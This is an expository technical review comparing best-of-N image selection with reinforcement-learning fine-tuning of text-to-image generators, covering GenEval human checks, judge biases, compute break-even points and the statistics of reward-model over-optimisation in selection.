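On the 258 prompts with objects that the GenEval reward recognises, single images from the original generator were correct 27.2 per cent of the time. Picking the best of 16 with that reward raised this to 43.2 per cent, and training the generator on the reward raised it to 54.6 per cent. The reward was slightly worse for selection than the VLM, which reached 46.0 per cent. A reward that is mediocre for selection can still be useful for training, perhaps because training averages its scores over many images, while selection depends on a few scores for one prompt.

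### What people saw

The automatic judges disagreed about the main test. Best-of-16 scored 9.6 points below the trained generator with the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points above it with the VLM judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had people judge one best-of-16 image and one image from the trained generator for every prompt, without telling them which generator had made each image.

People judged 70.4 per cent of the selected images correct, compared with 75.9 per cent of the images from the trained generator, a gap of 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.3). Bhatnagar had decided on this check after seeing the main result, so a second check followed, with its plan fixed before any of its images were generated. The gap in the second check was 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1), but it shrank to 2.3 points when the 38-billion-parameter model picked the images. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but so could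 part of the reduction.

These averages combine two very different cases. The table shows the picked image's lead in human judgments, in percentage points, over a single image from the trained generator. A negative number means the trained generator did better.

| Who picked, and from how many | No position in the prompt (319) | Position in the prompt (79) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, 16 images, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 | −5.5 |
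| VLM, 16 images, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 | −6.5 |
| Larger VLM, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 | −2.3 |
| Perfect picker, 8 images | +0.3 | −48.1 | −9.3 |
| Perfect picker, 32 images | +4.1 | −40.5 | −4.8 |
| A person, up to 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 | 0.0 |

When a prompt asks for a position, such as one object to the left of another, selection does much worse than training, whichever picker is used. On the other prompts it does about as well or better. The "perfect" picker in the table chooses by the automatic judges' verdicts, so people can still find its choices wrong. Overall, though, people passed 69.8 per cent of its choices from 8 images, close to the judges' 68.8 per cent. By people's verdicts it needs more than 8 images to match training, compared with 7.5 by the judges' verdicts, mainly because the judges had wrongly rejected about one in six of the trained generator's correct images.

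In the last row, people looked through the original generator's images themselves until they found a correct one. When the prompt didn't specify a position, they found one among the first three images 76.2 per cent of the time, while a single image from the trained generator was correct 75.9 per cent of the time. When the prompt did specify a position, they found one among eight images 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for a single image from the trained generator.

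The overall gap depends on the share of prompts that ask for a position. In the first check, the 20 per cent that did so had a deficit of 36.7 points and the other 80 per cent had a lead of 2.2, which averages to −5.5. With the same two figures, selection and training would tie if about 6 per cent of prompts asked for a position. The 2.2-point lead is uncertain, so that share is only a rough guide. GenEval's share is 18 per cent, close to the study's, but a service whose users mostly ask for portraits may have a much lower share.

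Selection also did clearly better on prompts that asked for two kinds of object in given numbers, such as four handbags and four bowls. In the first check, best-of-16 was correct on 36.7 per cent of these and the trained generator on 18.3 per cent. This may be because the training prompts had asked for a count of only one kind of object, but Bhatnagar did not test that explanation.

### Why selection fails on positions

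*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), a tutorial, observes that selection works mainly when the generator is already likely to produce high-reward images. The original generator is often unlikely to do so when a prompt specifies a position. When prompts specified both position and colours, even a perfect choice from 32 of its images succeeded only 58.3 per cent of the time by the automatic judges, compared with 73.4 per cent for a single image from the trained generator.

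Training made most of its difference in the first steps, which settle the rough layout. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts on which training had helped a lot and switched generators partway through the 40 steps. When the trained generator ran the first 8 steps and the original finished the image, 89 per cent of the gain remained, compared with 30 per cent when the order was reversed. Training did not seem mainly to repair near misses, because how close a failed image had come to passing did not predict whether the trained generator would succeed from the same seed.

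A simple theory describes what training would do if it only made the original's good images more common. Suppose a reward r is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, and that training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the original generator and β sets how strongly training penalises it. At the optimum, each image becomes more or less likely in proportion to e^(r/β). If the original is correct with probability q on a prompt and the trained generator with probability p, then

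p / (1 − p) = e^(1/β) × q / (1 − q)

Training would multiply the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. With a factor of six, a prompt's chance of producing a correct image would rise from q = 0.05 to p = 0.24. A perfect picker with six images from the original generator would succeed 26 per cent of the time. So for a hard prompt, the number of original images a perfect picker needs to match one image from the trained generator is about equal to the factor.

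The measured odds rose by a factor of six on average, but the factor varied between prompts far more than chance would explain, and it was larger where the original generator was weaker. If the factor had been six on every prompt, the trained generator's accuracy would have been 61.5 per cent instead of the actual 68.0. Fitting the factor differently removes this gap by construction, but the factor still varies between prompts. The trained generator seems to have learned more on its hardest prompts than a uniform reweighting would give.

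The trained generator also solved more prompts at least once. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, both generators solved 362 of the 398 prompts and neither solved 13. The trained generator alone solved 20, of which 13 asked for a position, and the original alone solved 3. The original later solved ten of those 20 when given 1,024 attempts. The labellers disagreed about some borderline colours and counts. After they agreed on written rules, the trained generator alone solved 20 prompts and the original alone solved 5.

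### Why the judges disagreed

Each automatic judge made a different kind of mistake. The table gives the share of images that each judge passed in the first check, separated by whether people had called the image correct:

| Judge | Correct, selected | Correct, trained | Wrong, selected | Wrong, trained | Reported lead of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM judge | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% | +0.5 |
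| Detector judge | 78.9% | 89.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% | −10.8 |
| Both must pass | 77.9% | 87.4% | 11.0% | 7.3% | −10.1 |

These error rates account for the reported gaps. People judged 70.4 per cent of the selected images and 75.9 per cent of the trained images correct. The VLM judge passed 95.0 per cent of the correct images in each group, along with 34.7 per cent of the wrong selected images and 18.8 per cent of the wrong trained images. Its overall pass rate was therefore 0.704 × 95.0 + 0.296 × 34.7 = 77.1 per cent for selection and 0.759 × 95.0 + 0.241 × 18.8 = 76.6 per cent for training. Because the judge passed more of the wrong selected images, its pass rates did not show the 5.5-point advantage that people found for training.

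Selection causes this leniency. A VLM had ranked each selected image above 15 others, so any error in it was probably one that VLMs overlook. In one example, the VLM judge passed an image in which a mouse lay inside a bowl, although people called it wrong. A judge can be accurate on random images and still be unreliable on images that a similar model has picked. Switching to another VLM did not solve the problem. Idefics3-8B, from another family, passed 32.2 per cent of the wrong selected images and 17.7 per cent of the wrong images from the trained generator, and a Qwen judge four times as large passed 33.1 and 14.6 per cent.

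The detector judge rejected too many correct images from the original generator, mostly because of colour. On prompts that mention colours, it passed 81.8 per cent of the correct images from the trained generator but only 60.7 per cent of the correct images selected from the original. The reward uses the same CLIP colour classifier as the judge, so training may have taught the generator to draw colours that this classifier recognises easily. The shared classifier is not the whole cause, because a difference of 12.6 to 20.6 points remained when Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a similar network trained elsewhere.

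The finding weakens the evidence from other tests that use one VLM to select images and another to judge them. For example, Rawal and colleagues selected images with Qwen2.5-VL and judged them with VQAScore on GenAI-Bench, so their reported gains from selection may be too high. Bhatnagar recommends having people check the selected images.

### When training pays for itself

On an A100 processor, generating and decoding one image took 1.75 seconds and the VLM picker added 0.04. Best-of-16 therefore took 28.7 seconds per prompt, 16.4 times as long as one trained image. If training takes H GPU-hours, it has paid for itself after

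M = 3600 H / (N (g + d + s) − (g + d))

prompts, where g, d and s are the seconds per image for generation, decoding and scoring. For N = 16, each prompt saves about 26.9 seconds, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training pay off after about 134,000 prompts.

The owner of the Flow-GRPO code estimates that this training run takes about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the figure to 267,000 prompts. A newer method reportedly reaches the same GenEval score after about 90 GPU-hours on faster H100 processors. Bhatnagar counts each H100 hour as three A100 hours and gets about 36,000 prompts. Someone who can download a suitable trained checkpoint, as is possible here, doesn't need to do any training.

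The calculation compares only computing time, but the two options also differ in quality. On prompts that specify a position, best-of-16 takes more computing time and is much less accurate than the trained generator. On other prompts, fewer than 16 images may be enough. If a service showed users three images from the original generator and let them choose, each prompt would take only 3.5 seconds more computing time than one image from the trained generator. At that rate, 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save computing time overall only after about a million prompts, though users would also have to spend time choosing.

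Training needs a reward that works for the prompts people will type, and such a reward is easier to build for counts and positions than for taste. Selection can still help after training, as best-of-16 raised one trained generator's accuracy from 68.0 to 77.8 per cent.

### How far the result carries

The prompts may favour training because their wording matches that of the generator's training prompts. They also cover few types, and when Bhatnagar resampled whole types instead of single prompts, the interval for the main gap ran from 23.3 points behind to 3.9 ahead. The split by position is better supported because it appeared in every check, but all the checks used the same 398 prompts and drew on the same pool of images from the original. Two researchers made nearly all the labels.

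The last row of the human-check table is the least reliable. Labellers saw the original's images for a prompt one after another, which may have made them more generous, and they finished most of this work after the planned deadline.

Most of the evidence concerns one generator and one trained checkpoint. FLUX.1-dev showed a similar gap of 8.1 points, but no person judged its images. Another checkpoint of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained without the KL penalty, was correct only 58.1 per cent of the time, and best-of-16 matched it. So the number of images that selection needs to match a trained generator depends on the training run, and is smaller when the training was less successful.

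The study also measures the images' correctness rather than their beauty. Selected and trained images had almost the same average score from an aesthetics predictor, about 5.4 out of 10, and their PickScores did not differ either. This is some evidence that neither method made the images look worse, but no people rated their quality.

### When both generators can draw a batch

Wang and Ying ask a different question: does the trained generator keep its lead if both generators draw the same number of images? They trained or downloaded versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made with four reinforcement learning methods and tested them on GenEval2, where the benchmark's own score, an average of a VLM's confidence in each requirement, picked the winner in each batch. The results for the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, and for a method of their own called QUPO, were:

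| Batch size | Original | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The Flow-GRPO version had lost its lead at 32 images, and by 128 the original was ahead. In the same table, one image from the trained generator scored 0.235, which the original would reach with only about two images.

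Their explanation uses score quantiles. Let ΔQ(u) be the difference that training makes to the score at quantile u, averaged over prompts. The trained generator's lead with a batch of N is then

lead = ∫ ΔQ(u) N u^(N−1) du

from u = 0 to 1. With one image, every quantile counts equally. With 128, half of the weight falls on the top 0.54 per cent of images. Suppose training raises every score below the 99th percentile by 0.05 and lowers every score above it by 0.05. The lead is 0.049 with one image, 0.035 with 16 and −0.022 with 128. Wang and Ying measured this kind of pattern on GenEval2.

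The reversal did not occur on every task. For prompts that ask for written text, the lead shrank but stayed positive, partly because scores approached their maximum. For human preference, the lead hardly shrank. In that test, PickScore was the training reward, and HPSv2 was used both to select images and to score the results. This is the closest of the three tests to choosing attractive images with a preference model, and the gains from training and selection added together.

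When the same metric selects the images and scores them, it acts as a perfect selector, which no user has. Wang and Ying repeated the GenEval2 test with one VLM selecting images and a different one judging them, and the reversal remained. Bhatnagar found that VLM judges tend to overrate images selected by VLMs, but here both generators' images went through the same selection, so the error does not necessarily favour either generator.

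In Bhatnagar's perfect-picker test, the trained generator's lead also shrank with more images but did not reverse. It led by 26.8 points with one image each and by 11.8 with 32, and on the hard prompts it still led by 14.1 points with 128. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Bhatnagar's prompts follow the wording used in training, and training raised single-image accuracy on them by more than half. On GenEval2, training raised the score by less than a third, so the trained generator started with a much smaller lead.

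During training, QUPO measures how much including an image raises the expected best score of a batch of k images, and combines the results for every k from 1 to 16. This gives a rare excellent image more credit than comparing its score with the group's average would. In the table, QUPO stays above the original at every batch size, but its lead at 128 images is only 0.015, and on ConceptMix, a second benchmark, it was 0.002. For large batches, QUPO mainly prevents the decline that training can otherwise cause, with little improvement over the original.

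### Selected images as training data

Selection can also supply training examples. A program generates a batch for each of many prompts, keeps the winners and continues the generator's ordinary training on them, with each prompt as the caption. Ideally, a single image from the new generator would be as good as a winner from the old one, so the batches would have to be generated only once. At Bhatnagar's speeds, generating and scoring 16 images for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 80 GPU-hours, excluding training.

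*CRAFT* (2026) follows this approach with stricter filtering. To add variety, it generates images from both the original prompt and a refined version, then scores them all against the original prompt. It keeps a set of images only if the refined prompt produced a higher reward than the original did. The filter can use three reward functions, alone or in combination. The 2024 tutorial describes a less strict alternative that keeps all the images but gives those with higher rewards more weight in the training loss.

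Without filtering, the generator would also learn the picker's mistakes, including many wrong layouts. In Bhatnagar's first check, people found that about 30 per cent of the VLM picker's winners were wrong, rising to about half for prompts that specified a position.

Training on a fixed set of winners also limits what the generator can learn. According to the tutorial, training on existing examples may not produce high-reward images unlike those in the data. One round of selection can draw only on the original generator's rare successes. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new images as the generator improves, so a layout that is rare at the start can become common enough to be rewarded regularly.

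## Why a larger batch can lower true quality

If scores and errors are normally distributed, any reward model that does better than chance will, on average, select a better image from a batch of 64 than from 16, and a better one still from 256. Real reward models don't always follow this pattern. The selected image's reward score keeps rising as the batch grows, but beyond some batch size its true quality may fall.

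### An inflated score, a smaller gain and a real loss

People use the word "over-optimisation" for several effects, some of which don't harm the user. The most common is that the winner's score overstates its lead in quality. With independent normal errors and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the overstatement grows from 2.65 standard deviations of true quality at N = 16 to 4.23 at N = 256. The user still gets a better image from the larger batch.

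This inflation can be large. Hu and Tang found that when language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions used to choose them than on separate questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Errors also make the true gain smaller than a perfect picker's, but selection still helps the user, and helps more with a larger batch.

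Over-optimisation in the strict sense means that true quality falls as the batch size N grows, so someone who generates 64 images ends up with a worse one than someone who generates 16. Detecting this requires measuring true quality at several batch sizes, because a widening gap between score and quality is not evidence of it.

Random errors alone can't cause such a fall in a single batch. Even a picker that assigns random scores returns an image of average quality, because all N images come from the same generator. Over repeated rounds, random errors alone can lower the winner's quality if later rounds produce worse images on average than the first, because the picker may choose one of those worse images by chance. Hu and Tang prove a similar result for loops that keep any new version with a better score on fresh questions. If every new version is slightly worse than the current one, quality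 drifts down even though each accepted version scored better than the one it replaced. In their experiments, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first were real improvements. However, the overall decline in their exploratory runs did not recur in their preregistered runs.

### Which images win

Whether a single batch can get worse depends on the images with the highest scores. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of images at score quantile u. Q(0.99), for example, is the average quality of images that outscore 99 per cent of the generator's images for the prompt. Best-of-N makes an image at quantile u N × u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user, so the expected true quality of the winner is

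V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

from u = 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues base their analysis on this identity, which they describe as standard. The reward model affects the result only through Q, and the batch size only through the weights N u^(N−1).

As N grows, the winners come increasingly from the very highest scores. With 4 images, half of the winners come from the top 16 per cent of scores. With 16 images, half come from the top 4.2 per cent, with 64 from the top 1.1 per cent, and with 256 from the top 0.27 per cent. A reward model can therefore rank most images well and still fail at N = 64 because its scores are unreliable in the top 1 per cent.

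The value of one more image depends on an even narrower range:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra image changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The factor u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the current winner lies below quantile u and the new image above it. It is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a 17th image depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 94th percentile, and the effect of adding a 65th depends mainly on the direction of Q around the 98.5th.

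Gui and colleagues prove that V can't change direction more often than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak too. The best batch size is then the first N at which one more image would not help.

### A rare flaw with a high score

An invented example shows how a rare fault can determine which image is selected from a large batch. Suppose one image in 100 has a garish glow, which the reward model scores above everything else. These images have a true quality of −1. The other 99 per cent have an average true quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their quality correlates at 0.5 with the score.

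If the batch contains no glowing image, which happens with probability 0.99^N, selection works as usual and gains 0.5 × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N normal draws. If it contains at least one, a glowing image wins. The expected true quality is therefore

V(N) = 0.99^N × 0.5 × m_N − (1 − 0.99^N)

| Batch size N | Chance that a glowing image wins | Expected true quality | Without the flaw |
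|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.82 | 1.41 |

Quality peaks at about 0.61 with 13 images. Beyond about 80 images, selection does worse than taking one image at random. If the glow affected only one image in 1,000, the peak would move to between 80 and 90 images, and a batch of 64 would still gain 1.04.

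A test of preference accuracy would barely reveal the fault. On pairs of ordinary images, the reward model picks the better one 66.7 per cent of the time. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs include a glowing image, so its overall accuracy is still 65.7 per cent. A reward model without the fault would have the same accuracy if its correlation with quality were 0.47 across all images. Selecting from 256 images with that model would raise true quality by 1.33 standard deviations, while selecting with the faulty one would lower it by 0.82.

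### A measured fall in language models

The experiments behind the theory of over-optimisation used language models, not image generators. In those experiments, "best-of-N" means generating N answers to a question and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The identity for V(N) also holds for images, but only tests on images can show whether Q starts to fall as N grows when an image reward model makes the choice.

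*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurement of this effect. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90 per cent of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The smaller models picked the answers, and the gold model's score counted as true quality.

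As the batch grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far selection moves from the original outputs, the gain followed

gain = d × (α − β d)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on batches of up to 60,000.

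The formula implies a much slower decline than the invented example shows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. KL grows only with the logarithm of N, so this takes a far larger batch. If the peak were at N = 64, a batch of 1,000 would still give 87 per cent of the highest gain, and the gain would reach zero only at nearly 900,000 answers. If image reward models behaved like this, moderately overshooting the best batch size would reduce quality only slightly, though it would waste computation.

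Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not delay over-optimisation. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one started with a higher score and gained less.

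Training on the reward caused the same rise and fall. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d × (α − β log d), with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N to reach the same score, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when compared at the same reward-model score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in the gold score. Selection has the advantage that the batch size limits its KL. A batch of 16 can't exceed 1.84, whereas training can keep moving the generator further from the original model.

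The experiment could miss some over-optimisation because it uses a gold model in place of human judgment. If the gold model shares a mistake with the smaller reward models, exploiting that mistake raises the gold score too.

### Which errors make quality fall

Gao and colleagues prove that if true quality is normally distributed and the reward model's errors are normal and independent of it, average quality rises in a straight line with the score, so a higher-scoring winner is better on average. The fall in true quality that they measured must therefore come from errors that have a different distribution or depend on quality.

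Gui and colleagues assume in their main theorem that true quality has a lowest and a highest possible value, and that the score is quality plus an independent error. The effect of a larger batch on true quality then depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rarer.

A simple case shows why. Suppose half of the images are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. An image that scores 10 is either a good one with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. The score is informative only if an error of 10 is much less likely than an error of 9. The table shows the share of images at each score that are good, for four kinds of error:

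| Score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Normal, twice as wide for bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% | almost 0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% | almost 0% |

With normal errors, each extra point makes an error less likely by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is strong evidence of quality. The winner's expected quality slowly approaches the highest possible value as the batch grows. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error less likely by the same factor, here about 2.7. All scores above 1 are then equally strong evidence of quality, so the expected quality of the best-of-N winner levels off.

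With heavy-tailed errors, here a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of the image's quality. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the generator's average, and any gain from selection at a moderate N is eventually lost.

In the last column, errors are no longer independent of quality. The reward model's scores are less consistent for bad images and are sometimes very high. Even though every error is normally distributed, the top scores go almost entirely to bad images, so picking the highest-scoring image is worse than picking one at random. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal, selection from a large enough batch ends up at the quality level where the errors vary most.

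Their simulations show that true quality can start to fall at small batch sizes. True quality had a standard deviation of 1, and batches went up to 512. With very heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the best batch size was 12, and quality then fell by 0.50. A more accurate reward model delays and reduces the decline but does not prevent it. Raising the correlation to 0.95 moved the best batch size only to 32, and quality then fell by 0.30. When errors were widest for bad outputs, one simulated reward model ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly, but quality still fell by 0.60 after peaking at a batch size of 32.

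Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reach similar conclusions when quality has no upper limit. They study keeping only outputs that score above a steadily rising threshold. When errors are independent of quality, average quality returns to its level before selection if the errors have much heavier tails than quality, and rises without limit if their tails are sufficiently light.

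They also show that it is not enough for errors to have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of the average. A score of 6 requires either an output of quality 6, which occurs about once in a billion, or a mediocre output with an error of 5 to 7. The mediocre output is far more likely, so the highest scores give almost no information about quality.

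To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 answers from a language model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They therefore think the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from errors that depend on quality, though they can't rule out heavy tails in the reward models in that experiment.

Gao and colleagues had suggested a similar cause. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Selection then favours answers longer than any in the training data, for which the rule fails.

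### How much selection can magnify an error

A bound by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, doesn't require knowing the shape of the errors, only their average size. Let ε be the square root of the reward model's mean squared error over the generator's outputs, and R the highest possible quality. The bound also uses the generator's coverage, C, which measures how rare good outputs are. If one image in 20 is good and an ideal picker would return only good ones, each of them becomes 20 times as likely and C is 20. For large enough batches, the winner falls short of the ideal picker's average quality by at most a constant times

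R × C × log(R/ε) / N + √N × ε

A larger batch shrinks the first term because it is more likely to contain a good image, but it increases the second because the reward model has more chances to make a serious mistake. Selection makes any given image at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error among selected images is at most N × ε², and the typical error is at most √N × ε.

The glowing images come close to this limit. If each scores 5 points too high, they contribute 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 to the mean squared error among ordinary outputs. Among winners at N = 64, they contribute 0.474 × 25 = 11.9, about 47 times as much.

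Balancing the two terms gives a best batch size proportional to (R × C × log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, reducing the reward model's error to one eighth makes the best batch size four times as large. The formula doesn't give an actual batch size for a particular prompt, because its constant is unspecified and C and ε are usually unknown.

The bound describes the worst case. Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows roughly with √N × ε, so a better guarantee would require further assumptions. Many reward models will do much better. With independent normal errors, for example, quality keeps rising as N increases, even though the bound's second term also grows.

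Experimental results also differ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as the batch grew. Gui and colleagues tested four newer reward models on the same problems, with answers from a different language model, and found no clear fall in accuracy for batches of up to 256 answers.

### How often it happened

Real failures were rare in the larger tests by Gui and colleagues. They used public data with 32 answers per question from four language models, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the share of correct answers among the four top-scoring answers with the share among all 32. The top four had a smaller share of correct answers in only six combinations,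 all involving code.

Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the expected rise and fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points compared with a random answer. Incorrect programs with top scores tended to be longer and more polished than other incorrect programs, and more of them had documentation. These features may have led the reward models to score them too highly, but Gui and colleagues did not test this.

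The same reward model could be safe with one language model and harmful with another. Among programs written by Llama 3 8B, those that the reward model Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average. Among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the highest-scoring ones were correct 12.7 points less often than average. Results for an image reward model may likewise not carry over from one generator to another.

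The format of the input can also matter. In a separate test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy showed no clear fall when the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, was given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256. The clear fall disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question was not the whole cause. Removing the question had also moved the answer into the user's turn, which may have disrupted the reward model's scoring.

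### Setting a cap with labelled outputs

Gui and colleagues use the same comparison to decide when to limit the batch size. They split the questions for each task into two halves. If the four top-scoring answers are worse than average in one half, they find the batch size from 1 to 32 that works best there and use it as a cap in the other half. Otherwise they keep N = 32. They then repeat this with the halves swapped. They test each cap only on questions they didn't use to choose it, so luck in the choice can't inflate the measured gain.

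Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points over best-of-32 (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.68). In the six combinations whose top-scoring answers were poor, the gain was 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8). A softer selection rule did about as well.

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the new check did, scoring 0.97 to the check's 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, since the six reward models ranked only 39 to 54 per cent of pairs of programs correctly. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.36, so scores alone did not identify the problem.

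For images, the main obstacle is the work of labelling them. Software can check a program or a mathematical answer, but people would have to judge most images. With 100 prompts and 32 images per prompt, that means 3,200 judgements for one generator and one reward model.

The check can also miss a rare flaw. In the invented example, the four top-scoring images in a pool of 32 would still be about two thirds of a standard deviation better than average, so the procedure would keep N = 32, where expected quality is 0.48, compared with 0.61 at N = 13. Someone who has already labelled the pool can avoid this by estimating V(N) for every N from the labels and looking for the peak, although a difference this small would take many prompts to detect.

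## Over-optimisation observed in selected images

To show that larger batches lead to worse selected images, an experiment must keep the generator and reward model fixed, vary the batch size, and have people judge the selected images. The image studies that report over-optimisation do only part of this. Those that vary the batch size rely on example images or automatic judges, and the most alarming results come from a method that optimises the score much more strongly than selection does.

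### Larger batches in the TextNorm experiments

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, came closest to a direct test. They generated batches of 16, 64 and 256 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 90 prompts and selected from them using CLIP, BLIP-2 (a successor to the network behind ImageReward), ImageReward, PickScore and their own method, TextNorm. They report that the images selected with BLIP-2 got worse as the batch grew. Some of the images selected with ImageReward showed objects that were only partly visible, and some of those selected with CLIP from the larger batches looked less realistic.

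The evidence for this decline is a figure of example images, which can't distinguish over-optimisation from bad luck. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the highest-scoring of 256 images is worse than the highest-scoring of a separate batch of 16 about a third of the time, even though the larger batch gives better results on average. Any imperfect reward model would therefore produce some striking examples of decline, even without over-optimisation.

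Kim and colleagues also had human annotators compare TextNorm's top four images with another picker's top four from a batch of the same size. TextNorm's images matched the prompt better at all three batch sizes. Against ImageReward and PickScore, they won two to three times as often as they lost, and their image quality was at most slightly worse. These comparisons don't show whether quality fell as batches grew from 16 to 256 images, because TextNorm could have kept its lead even if every picker's selections got worse.

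The study's benchmark provides firmer numbers on how well the pickers rank. It contains 550 prompts with 50 images each, all from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three annotators labelled every image good or bad, mainly by whether it matched the prompt. The table shows how often each picker gives a good image a higher score than a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Picker | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
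|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| TextNorm | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

BLIP-2 is the weakest picker on two of the three sets, which is consistent with the poor examples. On some prompts, a picker usually prefers the worse image, which the averages don't show. For six airplanes, ImageReward scored the good image higher in only 14 per cent of pairs and PickScore in 33 per cent. On such a prompt, using the picker to choose between two images makes a correct result less likely than taking one at random. These extreme figures may depend on very few images, though, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 probably drew six airplanes correctly only a few times in 50 attempts.

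These labels could also be used to answer the original question for batches of up to 50 images. Averaging over subsets of each pool would give each picker's accuracy, as judged by people, at each batch size.

### Scoring an image against contrasting prompts

TextNorm measures how much better an image fits the requested prompt than it fits similar prompts with a different meaning. For "a photo of two dogs", the contrasting prompts might include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". GPT-4 can write them, guided by examples of common failures such as wrong counts and missing objects. If c is the requested prompt and c₁ to c_m are the contrasting ones, the new score for image x is

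e^(r(x, c)/T) / (e^(r(x, c)/T) + e^(r(x, c₁)/T) + … + e^(r(x, c_m)/T))

where T, the temperature, sets how much small differences between scores count. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a contrasting prompt fits the image as well as the requested one does.

Kim and colleagues publish BLIP-2's scores for two images and five prompts. The last row of the table applies the formula to them with T = 0.01:

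| Prompt | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a deer and an orange (requested) | 0.407 | 0.411 |
| a deer | 0.347 | 0.432 |
| a deer and two oranges | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| a deer-like orange | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| an orange-like deer | 0.391 | 0.394 |
| Normalised score | 0.60 | 0.11 |

BLIP-2 would pick image 2 based on the raw score for the requested prompt. But image 2 fits "a deer" even better than it fits the requested prompt, which suggests that the orange is missing. The normalised score strongly favours image 1.

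The formula also removes any bonus that depends only on the picture. If a reward model adds the same amount for saturated colours whatever the prompt, every term in the fraction grows by the same factor and the bonus cancels. A bonus for real beauty also cancels, so TextNorm is better suited to finding correct images than attractive ones.

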